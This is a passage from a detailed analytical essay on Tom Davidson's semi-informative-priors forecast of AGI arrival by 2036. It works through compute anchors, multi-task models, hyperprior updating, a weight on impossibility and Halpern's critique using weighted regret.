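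Those figures are probably too high, because other sciences also acquired better equipment as they grew, and a fair comparison would account for that. Still, counting more things seems to raise the forecast only a little. It doubles both the number of future trials and the number of past failures, and the forecast rises from 7% or 8% to 11%.

### Biological anchors

Davidson also sets the first-trial probability for computation in another way, without using X or the 4.3%. He guesses how much computation would give a 50% chance of AGI, using the human brain and its evolution as guides. These guesses are speculative, and he says he doesn't literally believe any of them.

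Tom Davidson's compute-based priors start from estimates by his colleagues Joe Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra. Carlsmith estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, which comes to about 10^24 operations over a person's first thirty years, or roughly 10^9 seconds. The *lifetime anchor* gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time a training run uses that many operations. Cotra estimated that the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors performed 10^41 operations in total, and the *evolutionary anchor* gives a 50% chance by the time a training run reaches that number.

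The evolutionary anchor uses a late start date, based on what Davidson calls the brain-debugging hypothesis. It holds that the first AGI will need at least as much computing power as a brain, and that its developers will have to run it for at least two weeks to find and fix its faults. At about 10^15 operations per second for a brain, two weeks (about 10^6 seconds) takes about 10^21 operations. On this hypothesis, nobody could develop AGI with less computation, so earlier failures were inevitable and don't count. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, already about 300 times that minimum.

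The evolutionary anchor gives a higher probability of AGI for 2036 than the lifetime anchor, even though it requires 10^17 times as much computation for a 50% chance. With spending of $100 million, the probabilities are 13% for the evolutionary anchor and 8.9% for the lifetime anchor. With $100 billion, they are 22% and 16%.

This follows from the formula. With one virtual success, the forecast is c/(a + b + c), where a is the number of factors of ten that gave even odds of success at the outset, b is the number already tried, and c is the number still to come by 2036. For the evolutionary anchor, even odds lie 20 factors of ten above the starting point of 10^21, and developers had covered only 2.5 of them by 2020, so the forecast is 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. For the lifetime anchor, even odds lie almost as far away, 18.2 factors of ten above the compute a dollar bought in 1956, but developers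 had covered 17.7 of them by 2020 without success. That gives 3.3/(18.2 + 17.7 + 3.3), or 8.5%, close to Davidson's own result.

So the two anchors begin with similar chances per tenfold increase, and what separates them is how much failure they count. The lifetime anchor implied about a 49% chance of AGI by 2020, so its absence is a real disappointment. The evolutionary anchor implied only 11%. Exchanging the start dates makes the point more clearly:

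| Even odds of AGI at | Failures counted from | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (lifetime) | $1 of computation in 1956 | 8.5% | 15% |
| 10^24 FLOP (lifetime) | 10^21 FLOP | 38% | 54% |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution) | $1 of computation in 1956 | 5.9% | 11% |
| 10^41 FLOP (evolution) | 10^21 FLOP | 13% | 22% |

With the same start date, the evolutionary anchor gives the lower forecast. Davidson uses only the first and last rows. He rejects the second because it gives even odds of AGI within a range of three orders of magnitude, which is far too confident for such speculative numbers. He adds that its two ideas conflict, since the lifetime anchor allows for an AGI that runs on much less computation than a brain and the debugging hypothesis rules that out.

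These are good reasons for leaving out the 38% and 54%, but weaker reasons for leaving out the third row, which has no such conflict and would lower the average. The choice of pairing matters more than the biological estimates. For example, moving the debugging threshold up or down by a factor of 100 changes the evolutionary forecast from 13% to only 15% or 11%.

Some readers may find a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 operations too cautious, since evolution produced general intelligence with that much computation. Davidson kept the figure at 50% partly because the general rule works poorly when the probability at the end point is close to 1. Its tail is so long that assigning a 90% chance by 10^41 would place half of the probability within about a factor of 100 of the starting point.

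His central estimate gives equal weight to four versions: X = 5, the lifetime anchor, the evolutionary anchor, and a log-uniform alternative that assigns equal probability to each factor of ten between 10^21 and 10^41. Their average is 11% with the lower spending and 20% with the higher, or about 15% overall.

### Unit and start date together

The start date matters more when trials are measured in researcher-years or compute instead of calendar years, because a later start discards more failures. With calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. With researcher-years, the same change raises the central forecast from 8% to 10%. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and research grows by 16% a year, the change raises the forecast from 15% to 25%.

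The number of virtual successes, v, matters more for the same reason. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 reduces the researcher-based forecast from 7.9% to 5.8% at central settings, and from 15% to 8.8% at high ones. Davidson gives some weight to both a late start and a smaller v, and treats their effects as roughly cancelling out.

The table gives his results for AGI by 2036. High settings combine a first-trial probability of 1/100 with fast growth in researchers or spending. The late start is 2000 for the first two rows and a training run of 10^21 operations for the third.

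| Trial definition | Central settings | High settings | High settings and late start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more training compute | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The rows are not quite comparable, because in the first two columns the calendar-year and researcher rows assume a 1956 start, while the compute rows give half the weight to late starts. Without any late starts, X = 5 gives about 10% and the lifetime anchor about 12% at central settings. Most of the increase from 8% to 15% therefore comes from discounting the failure to build AGI in the decades when computers were small, and only a small part comes from counting compute instead of researchers.

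## Whether a constant chance per trial distorts the forecast

The general rule assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, whether a trial is a year, a 1% increase in research or a 1% increase in compute. Epoch AI describes the model as a series of Bernoulli trials, which are like repeated tosses of a coin with a fixed bias.

A constant chance per trial doesn't fit research, because later work builds on earlier work. Nobody could have built AGI in 1957, however lucky they were, since too many of the necessary ideas and machines did not exist. Yet if the yearly chance were known to be 1/300, the model would give 2021 the same chance as 1957, as if 64 years of discoveries had brought AGI no closer. Stranger still, when the chance is unknown, each failure lowers the estimate, so AGI looks most likely in the field's first year.

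A constant chance of success per trial is an absurd assumption for the whole history of the electric light, but a tolerable one for Edison's search for a filament. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made a light bulb even if thousands of them had worked on it for centuries. By the early nineteenth century Humphry Davy could make a wire glow, and decades of gradually better lamps followed before Edison's. Edison then tried one plant fibre after another, which was quite like a series of equal trials. The model applies to AGI only if the decades since 1956 resemble Edison's search more than the long history before it.

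Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser objected in their review to the assumption of a constant chance per trial. Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic but denies that it distorts the forecast much. He offers three replies: one can start counting trials later, require several tasks instead of one, or ignore the trials and judge the resulting curve on its own merits.

### Starting the count later

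If AGI was impossible for the first ten years, the forecaster can begin counting in 1966 instead of 1956. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the later start raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.3%.

But the 1/300 came from a judgement that AGI had a 25% chance of arriving within a century of 1956. Someone who still believes that, but now thinks AGI had no real chance in the early years, has to spread the same 25% over the remaining years before 2056. The last column of the table shows the result.

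| Failures counted from | AGI by 2036, first-trial probability 1/300 | AGI by 2036, 25% chance by 2056 |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 1966 | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| 1986 | 4.6% | 6.2% |
| 2000 | 4.8% | 7.8% |

The impossibility of AGI in 1957 is therefore a reason to raise the forecast, unless it also makes the forecaster doubt the 25%.

Davidson doesn't find this reply fully satisfactory. The chance of success would climb gradually rather than jump from zero to its full value in 1966, and the dependence of later work on earlier work would keep affecting it after that. He also limits how far the start can move to account for this dependence, because he thinks a forecaster as uncertain as the one he assumes should not still give AGI a very low yearly chance thirty years after Dartmouth.

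### Several tasks that must all be finished

His second reply replaces the single goal with several. AGI might require human-level vision, language, planning and social skills, or a number of separate breakthroughs. In this *conjunctive* model, AGI arrives when the last task is finished. Each task follows the general rule independently, so progress on one is no evidence about the difficulty of another.

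The chance of finishing all k tasks within m years is the chance for a single task, m/(N + m − 1), raised to the power k. A first-trial probability of about 1/100 gives a task a 50% chance of being finished within a century, so two such tasks have a 25% chance of both being finished. In the table, the chance of AGI in the first century stays at about 25% while the number of tasks varies.

| Tasks | First-trial probability for each | AGI within ten years of 1956 | AGI by end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036, given none by end of 2020 |
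|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/300 | 3.2% | 18% | 4.2% |
| 2 | 1/100 | 0.8% | 15% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 1/60 | 0.3% | 14% | 5.8% |
| 10 | 1/16 | 0.01% | 12% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 1/2.4 | 0.0002% | 12% | 6.9% |

If AGI requires completing two tasks, the model no longer gives an implausibly high chance of AGI in 1957. The chance in that first year is 1 in 10,000, and the yearly chance then rises for several decades before slowly declining. It overtakes the simple model's yearly chance after 25 to 50 years, and from about the 35th year on the two differ by less than a factor of 2.

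The forecast for 2036 goes up for the same reason as in the table of start dates. Probability moves out of the 1950s and 1960s, and the fixed 25% keeps it within the century, so later years gain it. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the chance of AGI within m years approaches 0.25 raised to the power 100/m, and the forecast for 2036 levels off at about 7%. Other first-trial probabilities behave similarly. By Davidson's figures, a hundred tasks raise the forecast from 12% to 15% for a starting value of 1/50, and from 1.5% to just under 3% for a starting value of 1/1,000.

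### What the fixed century does

The forecast depends heavily on that 25%. Suppose a forecaster who gave AGI a first-trial probability of 1/300 realises that AGI consists of two independent tasks, and thinks each is as hard as AGI had seemed. The chance of AGI within a century falls from 25% to about 6%, and the forecast for 2036 falls from 4.2% to 1.4%.

Davidson says he had already allowed for this. The achievements from which he derived his estimate, such as the moon landing, probably needed many separate advances too, and he went as low as 1/300 partly because AGI seemed to need even more. Lowering the 25% again would count the same consideration twice. That is a fair answer for anyone who chose 1/300 as he did, but not for a reader who took it from the historical list without considering how many advances AGI might need.

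The forecast also depends on fixing the chance of AGI within a century rather than some other period. At 1/300, the simple model gives AGI a 63% chance within 500 years. If a forecaster fixes that figure instead and assumes a hundred tasks, the chance within a century drops to 10% and the forecast for 2036 to 2.9%. Starting from 1/1,000, the same procedure lowers the 2036 forecast to 0.1%. Davidson notes that a forecaster could reach a very low forecast this way, by believing that AGI has so many independent parts that a century of effort has almost no chance of finishing them. He considers it reasonable to give this belief some weight but unreasonable to be confident in it.

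### Steps in sequence

Independent tasks can be done in parallel, but the objection that research builds on itself suggests a stricter model, in which nobody can begin the second step until the first is complete. Davidson also tried this *sequential* model, allowing at most one step per trial. It has no convenient formula, so he ran simulations.

The results resemble those of the conjunctive model but are more extreme. With ten steps, the yearly chance of AGI stays low for longer and exceeds the simple model's only after about fifty years, by which time the two again agree to within a factor of about 2. Adding steps lengthens the period of low probability and makes the later rise steeper.

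In a note, Davidson rejects any sequential model that keeps the chance low for more than about sixty years merely because AGI needs many steps. He argues that nobody in 1956 could reasonably have said that AGI needed so many steps that it could not arrive by 2020. The length of this low-chance period matters because 64 years had already passed by 2020. A period of fifty years would make little difference to the forecast, while one of eighty years would leave almost no chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson concedes that expecting eighty years would justify a low forecast, and that he analysed only a few kinds of sequential model. He has only an intuition, and no data, to counter the view that research of this kind normally takes three generations to become capable of success.

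### When the forecaster knows what is left

Both models account for the fact that AGI has not arrived, but not for how much remains to be done, so the forecaster cannot rule out that only one task is left. This feature affects the forecast more than the number of tasks does.

In the two-task version, each task had a 39% chance of being completed by the end of 2020. Given that AGI had not arrived by then, there is a 56% chance that one task remains and a 44% chance that both do. The chance of completing all remaining work by 2036 is 8.9% if one task remains and only 0.8% if both do. The weighted average gives the 5.4% chance of AGI by 2036, nearly all of it from the case where one task remains. In the hundred-task version, an average of only 2.4 tasks are still unfinished in 2020, and the chance that just one remains is nearly 30%.

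Knowing how many tasks remain greatly changes the forecast. Under Laplace's rule, one task still unfinished after 64 years has a 20% chance of completion by 2036. The chance of completing all the remaining tasks by then is 4% if there are two, 0.8% if there are three, as mentioned earlier, and 0.03% if there are five.

These figures assume the tasks are fully independent, which makes them far too extreme to describe real research. If one general method could solve all three remaining tasks, they would amount to a single task and the forecast would return to 20%. The true probability for any particular set of three tasks is presumably between 0.8% and 20%, but the model cannot narrow that range because it cannot represent partial correlation.

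Davidson suggests that a sceptic might more plausibly say that researchers have been attempting the remaining tasks for only a short time, perhaps five years. He did not model this, and it helps the sceptic only if there is also reason to think the tasks are hard. Five years of failure are weak evidence of difficulty, so if three such tasks each had a first-trial probability of 1/2, there is a 38% chance that all of them will be finished within the next sixteen years. With a first-trial probability of 1/60 each, the chance is 0.8%.

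The simple model's 4% can be defended against the objection only because the isolated forecaster doesn't know how much of the work is done. That defence is weak if the number is used as a forecast for people who know something about how much has been done.

### Multiplying ten conditions

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use this kind of knowledge in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between 10% and 45%. The essay lists ten conditions and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones hold.

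| Condition | Probability, given the earlier conditions | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for AGI exist | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
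| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Differing definitions of AGI explain part of the gap between this 0.4% and the judges' figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AGI that does most human work, including physical work, and that companies have already deployed on a large scale. Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks and requires no deployment. The essay's first three conditions come closest to Davidson's definition, and their probabilities multiply to 3.8%. The simple model with calendar years and a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives 5.2% for the twenty years from the start of 2023. The two very different methods therefore give similar probabilities for the part of the question they share, although the essay's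 remaining risks, such as war, could also delay AGI as Davidson defines it.

Multiplying the probabilities in such a list is correct even if the conditions are correlated, which is the usual objection, provided that each probability assumes the earlier conditions have been met. The conditions may well be correlated, because if the algorithms have been solved, the world is likely to be rich in money, talent and fast computers, and the other conditions will be easier to meet. If two conditions each have a 50% chance and always occur together, the chance of both is 50% times 100%, not 50% times 50%.

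Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipate this objection. They say they assumed that chip factories and power stations would be built much faster in a world approaching AGI than they are today, and that they raised their estimates of the risks of war and regulation because AGI would frighten governments. They also admit that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. The geometric mean of their ten probabilities is 58%. If it were 79%, the final answer would be 10% instead of 0.4%. Few people can tell a 58% event from a 79% one when it is twenty years away and depends on several others that have not happened, so the final answer is much less certain than the individual estimates appear to be.

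A related problem is that strength in one area can make up for weakness in another, as when very efficient algorithms compensate for slow progress in chips. Suppose success depends on the sum of five independent quantities, each symmetrically distributed around its average. The sum has a 50% chance of exceeding its own average, but the chance that all five quantities exceed theirs is only 3%. The essay allows for such compensation within its cost condition, which combines the range of possible software needs with the range of possible hardware progress. That condition has the lowest probability of the ten, 16%, and depends on an estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, at least 100,000 times the Carlsmith figure that Davidson uses. A forecaster who prefers Carlsmith's figure has a good reason to raise the 16% substantially.

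### Curves the rule can draw

Davidson's third reply is that the forecast can be judged without reference to the trials. A choice of first-trial probability and virtual successes implies a curve showing how likely AGI is to arrive in each year, as seen from 1956. If that curve is a reasonable belief for a forecaster to hold, it does not matter that the assumption of a constant chance per trial is unrealistic.

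With one virtual success, the chance that AGI first arrives in trial n is

β/((β + n − 1)(β + n)), where β = N − 1.

The first part, β/(β + n − 1), is the chance that all the earlier trials fail, and 1/(β + n) is the chance that trial n then succeeds. The curve always slopes downwards, and at the median wait of β trials it is about a quarter of its initial height.

Once there are enough failures to outweigh the initial doubt, the curve approaches the Pareto distribution that Fallenstein and Mennen favoured, which gives a 50% chance of success within a further period as long as the effort so far. Davidson thinks this is reasonable after a very long effort but unreasonable at the start, since after a single year of failure it would give even odds of success in the second year. His central values put that chance at 0.3%. After 64 years of failure, they give a 15% chance of success in the next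 64, and the figure approaches one half only after some thousands of years.

At the other extreme, as the number of virtual successes grows without limit, the curve becomes *geometric*. The forecaster is then certain of the yearly chance and learns nothing from failure. Someone certain that it is 1/300 would still say 1/300 after 10,000 years without AGI, which is why Davidson rejects this version. Using it makes little difference in the near term, raising the forecast for AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 5.2%.

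He also asks what would happen if the curve did not slope down at all. He reports 5.3% for a first-trial probability of 1/300 and 16% for 1/100, and concludes that a flatter curve would not change much. But these figures are the chances as seen from 1956, whereas the ones he compares them with assume no AGI by the end of 2020. Under that assumption, a flat curve gives 6.8% and 44%. His conclusion holds at 1/300 but fails badly at 1/100, because a flat curve at 1% a year adds up to a 100% chance of AGI by 2056.

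Davidson claims that other reasonable curves would change the forecast by less than a factor of 2. This also has to hold for a dozen families of curves that he lists but did not test. One of them is the log-normal, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. With the same 25% chance within a century and the same median of 299 years, it gives 4.5% for 2036, which supports his claim.

### Forecasts with a deadline

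The flat curve shows that the general rule cannot represent confidence that AGI will arrive by a particular point. Because the distribution has such a long tail, setting a firm deadline pushes most of the probability towards the start.

For forecasts of this kind, Davidson uses the *log-uniform* distribution, which spreads probability evenly over the twenty factors of ten between 10^21 and 10^41 operations. Setting aside 20% for the possibility that AGI needs more than 10^41 operations leaves 80%, or 4% for each factor of ten.

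By 2020 the largest training run had passed the minimum by about 2.5 factors of ten without producing AGI. That eliminates 10% of the probability, and rescaling the remaining 90% raises each factor of ten from 4% to 4.4%. If spending on the largest run reaches $100 million by 2036, developers will cover another 3.3 factors of ten, which gives a 15% chance of AGI. If it reaches $100 billion they will cover 6.3, which gives 28%. (Davidson's main table has 29%, but the working in his note also comes to 28%.)

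In this model, each failure makes success on the next attempt more likely, because fewer points remain at which AGI could arrive. After ten tenfold increases without success, the chance for the next would be 6.7%, up from 4% at the start, whereas under the general rule it would have fallen.

One might conclude that the log-uniform curve is the more optimistic of the two, since the evolutionary anchor, which covers the same range under the general rule, gives only 13% and 22%. But that version assumes a 50% chance of AGI by 10^41 operations instead of 80%. The comparison looks different when both curves start from the same belief:

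| Chance of AGI by 10^41 operations | Spending by 2036 | General rule | Log-uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100 million | 13% | 8.8% |
| 50% | $100 billion | 22% | 17% |
| 80% | $100 million | 31% | 15% |
| 80% | $100 billion | 46% | 28% |

For the same belief about the end point, the log-uniform curve gives the lower forecast in every case because it does not concentrate probability near the start. At 80% and the lower spending, the gap is slightly more than the factor of 2 that Davidson allows. The higher figures he reports for the log-uniform version come from greater confidence that as much computation as evolution used would be enough. That confidence rests on a claim about biology that the isolated forecaster cannot check.

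## Combining several versions into one forecast

An *update rule* turns the record of failure into a forecast. It consists of a first-trial probability, a number of virtual successes, a start date and a trial definition. Davidson finds many such rules plausible, and their forecasts for 2036 range from about 1% to 28%. A forecaster who cannot choose between them can give each rule a weight and average the forecasts. The starting weights are called a *hyperprior*.

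### Why the weights must change

Davidson explains the idea with a red button. A coin toss has determined how the button works. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80% chance of making a popping sound, and if it landed tails, a 1% chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is the average of the two, 40.5%.

Suppose a fair coin flip sets the chance that a button pops each time it is pressed, at 80% for heads and 1% for tails. If you don't know how the coin landed, the chance of a pop on the first press is 40.5%. If that press is silent, Bayes' rule cuts the weight on heads from 50% to 17%, because silence had a 20% chance after heads and a 99% chance after tails. The chance of a pop on the next press falls to 14%. Someone who kept the weights at 50% would still give a 40.5% chance after a thousand silent presses. In the same way, if one update rule gave AGI an 80% chance of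 arriving by 2020 and another gave it 1%, equal weights in 1956 should have become 17% and 83% by the end of 2020, because AGI had not arrived.

Fixed weights also lead to contradictions. Suppose Alex gives 50% to the view that each press of the button has an even chance of making a sound and 50% to the view that the button is dead. He must then think there is a 50% chance that it will ever sound. But if he never changes his weights, he gives every press a 25% chance, so he thinks the chance of at least one sound in three presses is 1 − 0.75³, or 58%, which is higher than his chance of a sound at any time. A bookmaker could sell him, for 58 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the button sounds within three presses, and buy from him, for 50 cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if it ever sounds. Alex would lose at least 8 cents whatever happens. If he instead updates his weights after each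 silent press, his chances for the three presses are 25%, 17% and 10%, which combine to a consistent 44%.

Davidson admits that he first thought updating the weights was optional and that fixed weights might even be better. Updating them doesn't count the failures twice, even though each rule already lowers its forecast as failures accumulate. That revision assumes the rule's starting point was right, while the weights express how likely each starting point is to be the right one. Forecasters do double count if they give a rule a low starting weight because it made early AGI likely, and then lower the weight again for the same reason.

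Updating the weights increases the overall effect of failure on the forecast. Someone who chose the number of virtual successes by judging how far a century of failure should move the forecast should therefore raise that number slightly, by about 0.2 on Davidson's estimate.

### Three first-trial probabilities

Take a forecaster who in 1956 gave equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000, with calendar-year trials and one virtual success.

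| First-trial probability | Weight in 1956 | Chance of no AGI by end of 2020 | Weight at end of 2020 | AGI by end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 33% | 12% | 7.4% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 33% | 61% | 36% | 8.9% |
| 1/1,000 | 33% | 94% | 56% | 1.5% |

Bayes' rule gives the new weights. With the 1956 weights the average forecast is 9.5%, and with the 2020 weights it is 5.4%. (Alex's contradiction turns up here too. Fixed weights give 9.5% if one averages the three sixteen-year forecasts, but 9.7% if one averages the yearly chances and then combines the years.)

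Nearly all of the fall comes from the 1/10 rule, which had made AGI by 2020 very likely. With only the 1/100 and 1/1,000 rules, the ends of Davidson's preferred range, updating lowers the forecast from 5.2% to 4.4%.

Differences in trial definition have similar effects. Davidson pairs a calendar-year rule that starts at 1/300 with various other rules, giving each rule in a pair a weight of 50%. When the other rule is the compute rule that treats a doubling of computation as equal to a doubling of research, updating lowers that rule's weight to 23% and the combined forecast from 13% to 8.3%. When the other rule is the evolutionary anchor, which counts few failures because it starts late, its weight rises slightly, to about 52%. Davidson reports 55%, but a rule could reach that only by giving AGI no chance of arriving before 2020. Updating therefore mainly reduces the weight of high forecasts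 from optimistic rules that start early, and has little effect on those from rules that start late.

### If AGI is impossible

A forecaster who doubts that AGI must arrive eventually can give some weight to the hypothesis that it is impossible. Under this hypothesis, every trial is certain to fail, so its weight grows with each failed trial. The table shows how a starting weight of 20% changes when the other 80% goes to a single calendar-year rule.

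| First-trial probability of the other rule | Weight on impossibility at end of 2020 | AGI by 2036, 20% starting weight | AGI by 2036, no weight on impossibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 21% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 23% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 1/100 | 29% | 6.3% | 8.9% |
| 1/50 | 37% | 7.9% | 12% |
| 1/20 | 52% | 7.7% | 16% |
| 1/10 | 67% | 5.9% | 18% |

The third column peaks at 8.2%, for a first-trial probability of 1/33. Anyone who starts with this much doubt and counts calendar years from 1956 therefore cannot reach a higher forecast, however optimistic their other beliefs are. Doubt has less effect when the count starts later. For the evolutionary anchor with spending of $100 billion, the same 20% doubt grows only to 22% and lowers the forecast from 22% to 17%.

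This technique is much older than AI forecasting. Laplace's rule gives zero probability to the sun rising on every future day, and in 1932 the British scientist J. B. S. Haldane amended it to fix this. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) describes how he gave the general law, that the sun always rises, its own share of the prior. If that share is one half and Laplace's uniform prior takes the other half, then n sunrises without exception raise the probability of the law to (n + 1)/(n + 2). For Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises, this is 1,826,214 in 1,826,215. The chance of an exception tomorrow falls from 1/(n + 2) under Laplace's rule to 1/(n + 2)².

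For AGI, the general law is that every trial fails. With one virtual success, the formula that Wagenmakers and colleagues give for less even-handed priors says that n failures multiply the odds in favour of the law by

1 + n/(N − 1).

In Davidson's figures, a starting weight of 20% is equivalent to odds of 0.25. With N = 300, 64 failures multiply those odds by 1.21, raising them to 0.30, a weight of 23%. With N = 10, the same failures multiply the odds by 8.1, raising them to 2.03, a weight of 67%.

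Haldane's even split would be far too pessimistic here. Combined with Laplace's rule, it would raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 98.5% by the end of 2020 and leave a 0.3% chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson's isolated forecaster knows that most experts consider AGI feasible and that human brains already do what AGI is meant to do, whereas an even split suits someone who knows nothing about the law in question. Davidson gives impossibility an initial weight of 10% in his central forecast and 20% in his low one. He raised this weight to allow for the view that AGI has too many independent parts to finish in a century, so it covers more than strict impossibility.

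The growth of this weight doesn't show that AGI can't be built, because failure so far is just as expected if AGI is only impossible before some later date. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) recalls Karl Popper's argument that if two hypotheses both make the evidence certain, that evidence cannot change the ratio of their probabilities. White swans in Raleigh, North Carolina, fit "all swans are white" and "all swans are black except in Raleigh" equally well. Likewise, "AGI is impossible" and "AGI cannot arrive before 2030" both made failure up to 2020 certain. A forecaster who began with 10% on each, and the rest on the 1/300 rule, would have about 12% on each by 2020. The record favours both hypotheses over the 1/300 rule but doesn't favour either over the other, and only the first rules out AGI by 2036.

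### The low, central and high forecasts

Davidson combines these pieces into three forecasts.

| Input | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Virtual successes | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Start date | 1956 | 85% on 1956, 15% late | 20% on 1956, 80% late |
| Starting weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Starting weight on total research | 30% | 30% | 40% |
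| Starting weight on training compute | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Starting weight on impossibility | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Yearly growth in AI research to 2036 | 7% | 11% | 16% |
| Largest training run by 2036 | not used | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| **AGI by end of 2036** | **1%** | **8%** | **18%** |
| **AGI by 2100** | **5%** | **20%** | **35%** |

The unrounded figures for 2036 are 1.3%, 7.5% and 18%, though a note gives the central one as 7.3%. The forecasts for 2100 also assume that AI research grows by only 4.3% a year after 2036 and that spending on the largest training run stops rising. These assumptions are one reason the central forecast rises only from 8% by 2036 to 20% by 2100, even though the period is five times as long. Epoch AI reads the central curve as giving an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and a median date after 2100.

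Davidson says he set the weights by intuition. He thought rules based on research and compute deserved more weight because they use more information, but less because they are more speculative, and he judged that these considerations roughly cancelled.

One can rebuild the central forecast from the year-equivalents and anchors that Davidson uses for each rule.

| Update rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by end of 2020 | Weight at end of 2020 | AGI by 2036 | Percentage points contributed |
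|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| Total research | 30% | 65% | 26% | 7.9% | 2.1 |
| Compute, with X = 5 | 5% | 61% | 4% | 8.8% | 0.4 |
| Compute, lifetime anchor | 10% | 51% | 7% | 11% | 0.7 |
| Compute, evolutionary anchor | 15% | 89% | 18% | 16% | 2.8 |
| AGI is impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% | 0 |

The contributions add up to 7.4%. Updating the weights hardly matters, since the 1956 weights would have given 7.6%. Epoch AI likewise concludes that the hyperprior and the weight on impossibility have little effect on the final numbers.

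The evolutionary anchor has a much larger effect. It starts with 15% of the weight but contributes almost two fifths of the forecast. Together with the lifetime anchor, it contributes nearly half, although the isolated forecaster was not supposed to have either. Moving their weight to the compute rule with X = 5 would lower the central forecast from 8% to 5.8%. The lower figure better reflects what the isolated forecaster could know, although X is itself estimated from the record of AI research.

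The other inputs matter most in combination. Lowering the first-trial probability to 1/1,000, with everything else central, gives 4.8%. The two biological anchors don't change, because they set their own starting probabilities. Using the low forecast's weights, which leave out compute, gives 4.1%, and making both changes gives 1.7%. A first-trial probability of 1/100 raises the forecast to 10%, a start date of 2000 for the calendar-year and research rules raises it to 8.1%, and both together raise it to 13%. Davidson reports that the late start adds only a tenth of a point, which is hard to reconcile with his own finding that it raises the research forecast from 8% to 10%. Combining faster research growth with $100 billion of spending, without the other changes, gives 9.3%.

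Davidson considers the low and high forecasts quite extreme because each uses several independent inputs that all push the result in the same direction. He also calls the range from 1% to 18% a confidence interval but doesn't give its confidence level.

### Whether one number can express this much ignorance

Joe Halpern, a computer scientist and one of the report's academic reviewers, objected to this last step of reducing everything to a single probability. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 1/2, and so, by symmetry, does someone who has no idea how the coin is biased, even though their states of knowledge are very different. Halpern granted that if one wanted a single estimate, Davidson's was probably as reasonable as any other. But he would not have bet money on it, and he asked whether Davidson would bet large sums on the ranges.

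He also doubted that the set of rules was complete. He guessed that ten clever people asked to list relevant factors would find more than Davidson had. For example, a government hostile to AI research might come to power, or one country might attack another that seemed close to AGI. Either event would change the chance of success per trial.

Davidson's model captures some of the difference between the two coins. After ten heads in a row, the probability of another is still 1/2 for the coin known to be fair, but 11/12, by Laplace's rule, for the coin of unknown bias. The number of virtual successes and the hyperprior both represent how easily new evidence should move a forecast. That information is lost only when the forecaster averages the rules and reports 8%. Halpern objects that decisions then depend on the 8% alone, if the decision-maker follows the usual advice to choose the action with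 the highest expected value.

The alternative he recommended comes from his own paper, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern, 2012). It uses a set of probability measures, each a complete assignment of probabilities, and gives each a weight that evidence can change. The decision-maker evaluates every action under each measure separately, rather than averaging the measures. This means calculating the action's expected *regret*, or how far it falls short of the best available action, and multiplying that by the measure's weight. The decision-maker then chooses the action whose largest weighted regret is smallest.

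Davidson replied that he had wanted to start with the simplest version of the analysis, and that comparing decision rules would require a much more ambitious report, listing possible actions and their value for each date of AGI. But he gave a toy example in which investing in AI safety research is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. AGI is far away under four of five equally weighted measures and near under the fifth. The expected value of investing is 3/5, which is less than 1, so someone who maximises expected value doesn't invest. But the largest regret from investing is 1, and the largest regret from not investing is 2, so someone who follows Halpern's rule invests.

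This caution fades as evidence comes in. If further failures cut the fifth measure's weight to less than half that of each of the others, its weighted regret would fall below theirs and the rule would favour not investing. However, only the largest weighted regret matters, so four sceptical measures count for no more than one, and a single alarming measure can decide the outcome. As with Davidson's hyperprior, someone still has to judge which measures to include and how much weight to give each.

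### Forecasts as sets and ranges

Under Halpern's approach, the forecaster would report all three first-trial probabilities above instead of combining them into 5.4%. The 1.5% would have a weight of 1, the 8.9% a weight of 0.65 and the 18% a weight of 0.13, where each weight is relative to the largest.

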